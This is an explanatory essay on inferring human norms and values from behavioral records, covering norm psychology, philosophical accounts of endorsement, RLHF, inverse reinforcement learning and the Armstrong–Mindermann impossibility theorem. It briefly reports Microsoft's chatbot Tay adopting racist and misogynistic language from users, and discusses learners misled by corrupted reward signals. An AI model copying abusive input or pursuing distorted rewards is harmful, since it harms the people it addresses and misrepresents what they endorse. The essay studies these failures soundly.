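# Separating what people did from what they endorse when learning norms from records

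## What people do and what they endorse

Norm learning means using evidence about people to work out which rules of conduct they hold. Most of this evidence comes from records, which are stored traces of human conduct or judgment, such as purchases, clicks, court decisions, and the ratings that companies collect from paid workers to train AI systems. Records are plentiful, and machine-learning systems are good at finding regularities in them. But a record shows what somebody did, and people often do things they do not endorse. To endorse an act or a rule is to stand by it as right. A system that treats every recorded act as a sample of what people think is right will learn their lapses along with their standards.

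Suppose a woman smokes a pack a day and wishes she didn't. Her bank statements show a purchase every morning, and software that inferred her wants from them would rank cigarettes among the things she values most. Many smokers share her wish. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues estimated in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About half (53.3%) had tried within the past year, and only 8.8% had recently succeeded.

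Institutions leave misleading records too. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the United States Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require states to provide a lawyer for every defendant too poor to hire one, and it decided appeals under that rule for two decades. It overruled *Betts* in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). A learner that treats every decision in the archive as equally good evidence of the law will give those earlier cases full weight, even though the Court has since rejected the rule they rest on.

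These records mislead for different reasons. The smoker disapproves of her habit while she practices it, so evidence of her view exists when she makes the purchase, but the purchase record doesn't contain it. The Court rejected its rule only later, so nobody could have learned of the rejection from the majority opinions of 1950. In such a case, a learner needs a later document and some way of connecting it to the earlier ones.

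### Descriptive and injunctive norms

Social psychologists distinguish the same two things at the level of groups. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued that the two motivate people differently. People treat what others do as evidence of what is sensible, and they respond to what others approve of because it can bring reward or censure. The paper also explains that the two are easy to confuse because people usually do what their group approves of. A learner that copies common conduct will therefore match what the group approves of much of the time, but it can't tell from the conduct alone when it doesn't.

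Their first experiment took place in a hospital parking garage, where 139 returning visitors found a handbill under the windshield wiper and no trash can nearby. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or scattered litter on it. On the littered floor, 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean one. When visitors had just watched a stranger drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6%. The public presumably disapproved of littering equally in both cases, so a camera in the littered garage would have recorded many people breaking a rule that the wider public holds.

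Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, compared the two kinds of norm at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were taking more than a ton of fossil wood a month. In two-hour blocks over five weekends, the researchers laid 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths, put up a sign with one of four messages at the start of the path, and afterwards counted the missing pieces. Some 2,655 visitors took part without knowing it.

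| Message on the sign | Kind of norm | Share of pieces taken |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | Injunctive | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | Injunctive | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | Descriptive | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | Descriptive | 7.92% |

As Cialdini and colleagues had predicted, the sign about widespread theft did worst and the plain prohibition did best. But the percentages are based on small counts, about 5 pieces out of 300 under the best sign and 19 out of 240 under the worst. They are also shares of wood, not of visitors, so one visitor who took several pieces could shift them, and statistical tests that treat each piece as independent will overstate the certainty. The difference between the two descriptive signs was not statistically significant. Every path had a sign, so the experiment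 can compare the messages but cannot show that any of them raised theft above its usual level. A 1998 Virginia Tech thesis, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, reported a theft rate of 2.1% in its control condition. That is suggestive, but it is a poor baseline because it comes from a different study that counted theft in its own way.

The source of the planted wood is more directly relevant to norm learning than the result is. The wood came from the park's "conscience pile", pieces that earlier visitors had stolen and then mailed back, often with apologies. A tally of thefts would include all of those visitors but wouldn't show that they had changed their minds.

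### Why conduct needs a further premise

Evidence of what people approve of gets a learner closer to what they endorse than evidence of what they do, but it is still evidence about what people happen to think. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, class "Many people find deception to be unethical" as a descriptive statement, alongside "The grass is green". They rely on a version of the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is", which holds that an argument with a normative conclusion needs at least one normative premise. So even if lying is acceptable, the fact that few people tell the truth gives no reason to think so.

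Kim and colleagues reject the premise that machines ought to have our values. They accept that, with this premise, a description of our values would validly imply conclusions about what machines ought to do. But most people cheat a little, they point out, and a machine that copied the cheating would do harm. They also think the premise defeats itself, because people do not want even for themselves all the values they observe in others.

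This reply is strong if "our values" means whatever our conduct displays. Someone who means the standards we would stand by can accept everything it says about cheating, since cheating is not among those standards. The general premise survives on this second reading, but its defender must still do the hard part, which is to explain how to find those standards when they cannot be read off conduct.

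Kim and colleagues call a system mimetic if it takes its standards from human activity, whether behavior, survey answers or language. An anchored system ties its behavior to concepts of intrinsic value such as honesty or fairness, and a hybrid does some of both. One of their examples of mimicry is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up racist and misogynistic language from the people who tweeted at it. A robotic wheelchair built by Johnson and Kuipers also imitated the people around it, but those people were considerate, so it learned to keep to the right and behaved well. The same method would produce a "demon wheelchair" among the jostling crowds of a New York street. Kim and colleagues count the well-behaved wheelchair as a hybrid because its designers had picked a setting with considerate pedestrians. Choosing which records to learn from is thus one way to introduce the normative premise,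 usually without stating it.

An anchored system still uses facts about conduct. Kim and colleagues propose a generalization test as one anchor: a person may act on certain reasons only if she can rationally believe that those reasons would still hold if everyone to whom they apply acted the same way. A shoplifter who steals because he can get away with it fails the test, since if everyone in his position stole, shops would lock up their goods and he would no longer get away with it. A driver who pushes into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap passes the test where other drivers expect this and make room, since everyone already does it and the traffic flows. Where they do not expect it, the driver lacks that justification. The learner therefore has to find out what local drivers accept, but that finding is only an input to the test. The drawback is that somebody must choose the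 anchors and defend them to people with other ethical views.

### Four accounts of endorsement

A learner that aims to do more than mimic people has to know what it means to endorse an act, because that determines where to look for evidence. There are at least four accounts of endorsement, and they imply different sources of evidence.

The best-known account of endorsement looks to a person's attitudes toward their own desires. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, separated first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He gave most importance to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. (A doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want to give in to it, has a second-order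 desire without the volition.) An addict who hates his addiction wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt describes him as identifying with that desire and withdrawing from the other. On this account, a learner would give little weight to a smoker's purchases and a lot to her failed attempts to quit and what she says about them.

Frankfurt also describes an addict who has no view about his desires and follows the strongest. He calls such an agent a "wanton", and adds that ordinary adults act wantonly some of the time. Many of the acts in behavioral records, such as half-attentive clicks, may be like this. If so, the person neither endorsed nor disowned them, and a system that sorts every act into "endorsed" or "disowned" will mislabel some.

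A second-order volition need not be a moral or considered judgment. Frankfurt allows that people can form such volitions capriciously and says that they express evaluations only in the sense of being preferences. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, distinguished desiring a thing from valuing it, which means thinking it good. In his example, a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath does not value doing so at all. Since norms concern what people think right, Watson's distinction seems the closer fit for norm learning, but in practice both accounts leave the learner relying on much the same evidence, largely what people report about themselves. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy and found that beliefs about what other people did predicted behavior better than other relevant beliefs,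 although respondents rated them least important to their decisions. People who misjudge what moves them may still know what they approve of, but the result is a reason for caution about self-reports.

People also misjudge what is good for them, and ideal-advisor accounts correct for this. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a version of a person who has full knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasons about means and ends without error. He then asks what this advisor would want the actual person to want in her actual situation. This can differ from what the advisor wants for herself, since she has no use for more information but would want her less informed counterpart to seek it. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, milk would make him worse, and the informed Lonnie would want him to want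 clear fluids. Lonnie's behavior favors milk, and very likely so would anything he said about himself, so it takes medical evidence to settle what is good for him.

Railton offers this account as a theory of what is good for a person, apart from morality, and he accepts that some people might turn out to have interests that others find repulsive, so using it to identify norms extends it beyond its original purpose. He also concedes that giving someone all the information the theory requires may change her psychology, and with it the interests one set out to measure. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the analysis can hardly achieve all its goals together. Some changes in what people want, such as those an addictive environment produces, are not gains in information, so appealing to the better-informed self does not settle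 which set of wants to honor.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise that last difficulty in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, where they conclude that AI systems should not aim at anyone's preferences, informed or otherwise. In their view, a system should meet standards that suit its social role and that the people with a stake in it agree on. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should respect its user's autonomy and refuse to harm third parties. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that can write out copyrighted stories. The survey would measure enjoyment, but a fair agreement might give copyright holders a veto. A learner would therefore need evidence of what the affected parties could accept, which means actual agreements where they exist and otherwise the reasons each side could give.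 Often no agreement exists, and they then allow an appeal to what people would agree to if they negotiated. This keeps the approach usable, but the learner has to guess how that negotiation would turn out.

Courts and legislatures require a different test of endorsement, because institutions have no cravings or inner life. On an official-acts account, an authorized body endorses whatever it has enacted or decided through its proper procedure and has not since withdrawn. Justice Hugo Black thought *Betts* wrong and dissented from it in 1942, but his view did not become the Court's position until 1963, when he wrote the decision in *Gideon*. These records are public and dated, which makes them the easiest evidence for a machine to use, but they don't show whether the body was right. Kim and colleagues recall that a Pennsylvania convention officially voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

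The accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same conduct. Another of Frankfurt's characters, the willing addict, is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore his craving if it faded. Suppose he is a nurse who smokes on his breaks beside the main door of a hospital, where the hospital's board has put up a shelter for smokers. Security cameras have recorded him there for years. On Frankfurt's account, he wholeheartedly endorses his smoking. Railton's advisor, vividly aware of what lung disease is like, would probably want him to want to stop, although that depends on facts about this nurse. Patients with breathing trouble, who have to walk through the smoke, could reasonably reject a rule that lets staff smoke at the door, whatever the nurse feels about it, but they would have no such complaint about his smoking at home. The board has authorized the spot, so smoking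 there remains officially approved until the board takes the shelter down.

A learner that knew everything about the case would still have to choose a verdict, so more footage would not help. But the accounts need not compete everywhere, since they suit different subjects. The official-acts account suits law, where the question is which rules are in force. Frankfurt's or Watson's suits a person's own habits, and agreement among the parties suits conduct that affects others. It is a mistake to use evidence that fits one account to support a conclusion that belongs to another, such as citing what users enjoy as proof of what everyone affected could accept.

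### How a machine learns from records

In AI research, a policy is a rule for which action an agent takes in each situation. The smoker's might be to light up after every meal and never indoors. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent values it. The numbers are a modeler's summary and need not correspond to anything in the smoker's head. A system can copy her policy without a reward function, but then it simply smokes when she does. Researchers learn the numbers in the hope of capturing what she wanted, so that a system can pursue it in situations the record doesn't cover.

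One way to get the numbers is to ask people for judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, people compare answers from an AI system and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model that tends to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The reward model can then score answers that no person has seen, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the raters are typically judging whether an answer meets some criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than reporting their own wishes. This makes their choices much better evidence of a norm than the smoker's purchases are.

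The raters do not all agree, and the training pools their ratings. According to work that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, this pooling is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to how voters rank it. Kim and colleagues had questioned the use of the same rule in a system that decided which option was ethical from the public's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Concluding that an option is right because it has the most points requires a premise linking the two, and they doubt that the premise is true. A reward model built on pooled ratings needs a similar premise for its scores to represent what is right and not only what raters tended to pick.

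The other way is to observe behavior, as inverse reinforcement learning does to infer an agent's reward function. This requires an assumption about the planner, the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. If the smoker's planner reliably picks the option with the highest reward, then smoking must have a higher reward than abstaining, because she smokes after every meal. Allowing for random slips changes little, since a daily habit is too regular to be a slip. But if a craving can override the rewards in her planner, the same behavior fits a reward function that ranks abstaining first. The record supports both explanations equally, and preferring the simpler one does not solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simplicity cannot exclude even the possibility that people systematically pursue what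 they value least.

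## Why behavior alone cannot show what people endorse

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the smoker's problem into a theorem. They assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so further observation could teach it nothing. The observer must still split that policy into what she wants and how she goes about getting it.

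In their notation, π is a person's policy, R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1, and p is a planner, which produces the policy p(R) from R. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and weakness of will. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π, that is, if someone with that planner and those rewards would behave exactly as the person does.

### Any reward function fits any behavior

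The theorem has two parts. First, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Second, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. An observer can therefore infer at least one reward function from the behavior by assuming a planner that can produce it, or infer a planner by assuming a reward function, but cannot identify either from the behavior alone.

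Armstrong and Mindermann call three of the compatible pairs degenerate. The first pairs an indifferent planner, which always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything. The second pairs a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The third pairs an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that function.

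The table shows these for two actions in one situation, where the smoker has finished dinner and has a pack of cigarettes in front of her. Her policy is to smoke. The last two rows add the explanation most people would give, with invented numbers, and the reverse of that explanation.

| Pair | Planner's rule | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | What a helper maximizing this reward would do |
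|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Smoke, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy | Take the higher number | 1 | 0 | Offer a cigarette |
| Anti-greedy | Take the lower number | −1 | 0 | Hide the pack |
| Intended | Take the higher number, but smoke if a craving strikes | −1 | 1 | Hide the pack |
| Intended, reversed | Take the lower number, but smoke if a craving strikes | 1 | −1 | Offer a cigarette |

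All five pairs predict that she smokes. The anti-greedy pair leads to the right help here, but only by accident. It also implies that she hates everything else she does, from eating breakfast to phoning her sister, so a helper that relied on it would try to stop her from doing those things too.

How much harm could a helper do if it can't tell these pairs apart? Write V(π, R) for the total reward it can expect from following policy π when R is the true reward function. Its regret, Reg(π, R), is the gap between the best total any policy could achieve under R and V(π, R). Then for every policy π that the helper might follow:

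max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Whatever the helper does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function it cannot rule out. This bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies systems that see their rewards through a channel that may distort them. The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. A policy that does well under one does equally badly under the other, so no policy does well under both.

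The smoker example shows how tight the bound is. Suppose the true rewards are either those of the intended pair or those of its reversal. A helper that always hides the pack has a regret of 2, the maximum, if she wants to smoke. A helper that decides by tossing a coin has an expected reward of 0 in either case. The best available reward is 1, so its regret is 1, half the maximum. No other rule guarantees a lower regret.

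### Why the simplest explanation does not help

None of this is very surprising, as both papers acknowledge. If a planner can be anything at all, behavior has no fixed connection to wants. Scientists face the same problem whenever infinitely many curves pass through their data points, and they usually solve it by preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more striking claim that preferring the simplest hypothesis does not solve the problem here.

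They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. For any compatible pair, adding the short instruction "apply p to R" turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Adding a few symbols to a program for the policy also turns it into a program for any of the degenerate pairs, such as "ignore the rewards and do π" or "give 1 to whatever π does, then take the highest number". If the two conversions together add at most c symbols, the shortest program for each degenerate pair is at most c symbols longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.

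Reversing a pair also adds almost nothing to the program's length. The reversed planner, −p, does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) yields the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and the lengths of the two programs differ by at most c. Engineers routinely describe machines either as maximizing rewards or as minimizing costs. An engineer who wrote the intended pair in terms of costs would assign 1 to smoking and −1 to abstaining, with a rule to choose the lower number, as in the table's last row. The program's length doesn't indicate whether to read its numbers as costs or as rewards.

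Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy and that the three degenerate pairs fit. They also prove the two claims about length, but only for a description language in which the conversions are short. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a one-symbol name and everything else takes pages to describe. The lengths of programs in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and which languages count as reasonable is an open question. This gap looks small in practice, because every programming language in use can express "take the maximum" or "put a minus sign in front" briefly.

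A larger gap is that they only conjecture, with informal arguments, that the pair people would judge reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong that effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so any particular pair must contain many choices that the policy does not settle. People have also long looked for a simple way to infer values from conduct without finding one.

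These points show that the intended pair is complicated, but the conjecture also requires it to be longer than the shortest program for the policy. A human being's policy is enormously complicated too, and perhaps the shortest program for everything the smoker would ever do includes something like her wants and weaknesses. Physics also allows silly splits, such as letting the universe start out empty and writing every later event into its laws, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the real laws. If the conjecture is false, a learner guided by simplicity might get the right answer after all. In the usual formal version, each extra binary digit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis that is ten digits shorter is about a thousand times as probable. But this would be an odd way to learn what someone values, because the choice between the intended pair and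 its reversal could depend on whether the language has a shorter word for "maximum" or for "minimum".

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold for measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. Penalizing only complex rewards favors the indifferent planner, whose rewards are all zero, and penalizing only complex planners favors the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow pairs that combine the indifferent planner in some situations with the greedy planner in the rest.

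### Possible ways out

More data helps an observer infer what people want if they choose rationally. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists make this inference from sequences of choices. Even with rational people, behavior alone doesn't determine the rewards, beliefs and discounting behind it. By their count, a policy for 10 situations and 3 actions contains 20 free numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discounting contain 321. Researchers therefore add restrictions. They may fix the reward of one action in each situation beforehand, but if they fix it wrongly, the model will still fit the behavior perfectly. Observing a rational person in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards up to a constant, according to a proof they cite, and some predictions about new circumstances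 hold even when the rewards remain uncertain. Observing more environments doesn't solve the problem for an observer who doesn't know the planner, since π in the theorem can already cover every environment.

People infer each other's wants from behavior all the time. Anyone who saw the smoker throw away a pack on Monday and buy another on Tuesday could guess why. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can do this only because they share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. Correctly predicting what the smoker will do doesn't favor any one of the compatible pairs, because they all predict the same behavior. Agreement among observers shows that they share assumptions, but those assumptions might still be wrong. Observers also don't always agree, and a 1984 study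 by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

The theorem also applies if we ask the smoker what she wants. Speech is behavior, so her complete policy includes saying that she wishes she could quit, and the indifferent planner reproduces that remark just as it reproduces the smoking. An observer who treats the remark as evidence of her values is making a normative assumption, roughly that what people say calmly about their habits is a better guide to their values than the habits are. That assumption is sensible, but the observer can't derive it from the record.

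The theorems leave out evidence about how a brain reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls against Bob instead of folding. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites. Someone who could inspect her decision procedure could tell which case it was. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half.

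This reply might well eliminate the indifferent planner, since people do seem to weigh outcomes. But an observer also has to know what the parts of the procedure stand for, and neurons don't come with helpful names as a program's variables can. Suppose a scanner found one signal in the smoker's brain that rose when she saw a cigarette and another that rose when she thought about quitting. Somebody would still have to decide which signal represents her values and which one interferes with them.

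Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions will be enough to infer preferences from behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) tests two assumptions about people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. The weaker one is that the viewer has "no regret", meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks toward zero. An observer can then do well by guessing that whatever she chose last is best. In the simplest setting, the observer's total loss from wrong guesses is at most 1 plus a bound on her own total loss. But no method can reliably recover how much she values each option, because for every method there is some viewer for whom its total error keeps growing in proportion to the number of choices.

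The stronger assumption is that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). The rationality parameter β sets how closely her choices follow the values, and at β = 0 she chooses at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if her own estimates of the values converge on the truth, an observer can infer how much she values each option from how often she picks it. Neither assumption helps with the smoker, because after thirty years of daily smoking, both imply that she values smoking most.

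Assuming that the evidence is mostly sound may not be enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which the learner knows that at most two situations give misleading rewards, but not which ones. With 100 doubtful situations, a learner that reasons correctly from its starting beliefs can still end up losing an average of 0.99 per step, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

Assumptions that are nearly right can also fail. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike. If an observer is wrong by any amount about how steeply a person discounts later rewards, or about how her actions change her situation, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. An error in β does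 no harm, since it changes the size of the inferred rewards but not how they rank policies. These failures are worst cases, and restricting the reward functions under consideration might avoid some of them, provided that the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

### When people discount the future unevenly

Even an observer that knows the planner exactly can be unable to infer what a person endorses from her behavior. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away gets the weight γ^t for some fixed γ, so each further step of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Under that assumption, a Boltzmann-rational person's behavior determines how she ranks all policies. But many behavioral studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Partial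 Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that the behavior of such people can be insufficient to determine even which policy is optimal.

In their example, a person decides whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, while going home is worth 0 at any point. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before she buys the membership, so it beats going home. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. What she does depends on how she plans. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she never buys the membership.

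We can add a second visitor who isn't in the paper. She rather likes buying memberships and gets little out of exercise. Both visitors are naive.

| | First visitor | Second visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −2 |
| Reward for enjoying the benefits | 30 | 2 |
| Value of buying, at the door | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once a member | −1 | −1 |
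| Value of exercising under exponential discounting, γ = 0.9 | 11 | −0.2 |

Their choices have the same values at every step, so the two women behave identically, even if both make Boltzmann-random errors. An observer could never tell them apart by their behavior. Yet under exponential discounting, the first should exercise and the second should go home.

Skalse and Abate show that this is the normal case. For resolute, naive and sophisticated people alike, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behavior but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. This holds in nearly every environment where choices affect what happens next, unless the two ways of discounting give the same relative weight to a reward one step away. The difficulty arises only when a helper applies the learned rewards with a discount function other than the person's own. A helper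 that copied the visitors' impatience would not need to tell them apart, because it would send both home. But the first visitor might want help with her impatience, and the system would then need information that her behavior doesn't contain.

### The statistical case against copying behavior

The theorems assume perfect knowledge of what people do, but real data is far from perfect. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should avoid fitting AI systems to observed human behavior before deployment unless they have to. Many of the errors in such data do not shrink as the sample grows. For example, the people who answer may differ from those who refuse, and some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read or pick the first option on a list. People also change in response to the systems trained on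 their behavior, so a chatbot's earlier answers may shape the judgments that developers later collect to improve it.

Rodemann and colleagues prefer what they call prescriptive alignment, which starts from principles that people have stated and agreed on in advance. They argue that people are better at recognizing sound principles than at following them. For example, most people accept transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. In experiments they often violate it anyway, particularly when they have many options to compare. A system that learned from their choices would learn these inconsistencies. One remedy is to build the principle into the questioning. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, the system records a preference for tea over juice without asking. The resulting preferences can't be circular, but if either answer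 was careless, the system will draw further conclusions from it and skip the question that might have exposed the mistake.

The case study compares two methods of choosing words when a language model, GPT2-XL, generates text. The method called DoubleExp scored higher than contrastive search on resemblance to human writing, 87.2 to 82.8. Contrastive search scored higher on a measure built from stated criteria, coherence and variety, 89.7 to 82.2. Human judges also preferred contrastive search, 66% for coherence and 59% for fluency. The model is old, and the judges' preferences are themselves observations of human behavior. The result therefore supports asking people to evaluate text over copying how they write, but it doesn't show that principles are better than observation in general.

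Rodemann and colleagues accept some use of observation. They acknowledge that training on human feedback has improved the performance of language models, and they support having people inspect and correct a model after training. But they want developers to state their assumptions openly. Those assumptions would have to go beyond consistency rules such as transitivity. A woman who smokes after every meal violates no such rule, and neither does the greedy pair that gives her smoking a reward of 1. To treat the smoking as a lapse, a system needs a principle about which of her acts and statements express her values.

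## Models of human error in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers who infer values from behavior have to build such a principle into the planner, because the impossibility theorem rules out inferring it from the behavior. The usual planner allows only for random slips. Over the past decade, some researchers have replaced it with planners that make specific, recognizable mistakes, or have tried to learn the mistakes from data.

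### Random error and the Boltzmann formula

The usual planner is Boltzmann-rational. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. The probability of choosing a is then

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / (sum over all available actions a′ of exp(β × Q(s, a′)))

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. With two options, the odds of choosing the first over the second are exp(β × the difference in their values). An observer can therefore work out this difference from choice frequencies by dividing the natural logarithm of the odds by β.

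Suppose the smoker lights up after 95 meals out of 100. The odds are 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is about 2.9, so with β = 1 the observer concludes that smoking is worth 2.9 more to her than abstaining. The difference rises to 29 if β is 0.1 and falls to 0.29 if β is 10, but no positive β makes abstaining the more valuable option. The formula allows people to choose the worse option sometimes, but never more often than the better one, so the observer must treat a lapse that happens most of the time as a preference. Seeing more of the same habit makes the observer more confident in that conclusion.

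In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) point out that a model can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about what she values. They use the same example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit.

The assumption does less damage where people mostly do what they want. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Drivers miss turns, but presumably not always in favor of the same road, whereas a craving biases choices in the same direction every time.

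Like cravings, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks take causes one-sided error. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who treats his error as random noise has no reason to favor either explanation, but one who knows about this tendency will favor the first.

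### Hyperbolic discounting

The error that researchers have modeled most carefully is impatience that grows as a reward gets close. In the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kd), d is the delay in days and a larger k means more impatience. For a person with k = 1, choices between 100 dollars and 110 dollars a day later look like this:

| Choice | Weighted value of $100 | Weighted value of $110 | She prefers |
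|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | $110 |

On the thirtieth day, she faces the choice in the first row again and takes the 100 dollars. An exponential discounter never reverses a preference this way. The numbers are exaggerated, since hardly anyone would trade 100 dollars next month for 4 dollars today, but any k above 0.1 produces the same reversal.

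As in the gym example, such a person may be naive or sophisticated about her own later choices. Evans and colleagues model the difference by how an agent counts delays when she predicts those choices. A naive agent keeps counting from today, so she expects to weigh a temptation next week just as she weighs it now. A sophisticated agent restarts the count at zero for each future choice, because she will be counting from that moment when she makes it.

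### Inferring values, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues test these ideas on a small street grid where people walk to lunch. It has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. A naive agent called Alice sets out on the shortest route to the cafe but goes into the farther donut branch when she passes it. Her path doesn't fit someone who wanted a donut all along, because the other branch was closer, or someone who simply wanted the cafe. A sophisticated agent called Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

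In their model, the agent receives each restaurant's immediate value on arrival and its delayed value one step later. To see how Alice's path can be informative, suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, and the cafe is worth 0 on arrival and X a step later. The donut branches are 2 and 3 steps from Alice's starting point, and the cafe is 5 steps away. As before, k = 1.

| Where Alice is | Nearer donut branch | Farther donut branch | Cafe |
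|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83 | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.5 | X/7 |
| At the door of the farther branch | Behind her | 10 − 10/2 = 5 | X/4 |

Alice sets out for the cafe only if X is above about 5.8, and she gives in at the door only if X is below 20. A donut is worth 0 to her in total. So if Alice is naive, her eating a donut on this route is evidence that she values the cafe more than a donut, though not enormously more.

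The observer also has to infer whether Alice is naive. Evans and colleagues describe an agent by her values, her beliefs about the world, how random her choices are, her discount rate k, and whether she discounts at all and, if so, naively or with foresight. They start by treating a wide range of combinations of these settings as equally likely. They then calculate how probable the observed path is under each combination, and use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each combination is given the path. From Alice's path, and assuming that she knows which restaurants are open, they infer that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and somewhat prefers the cafe.

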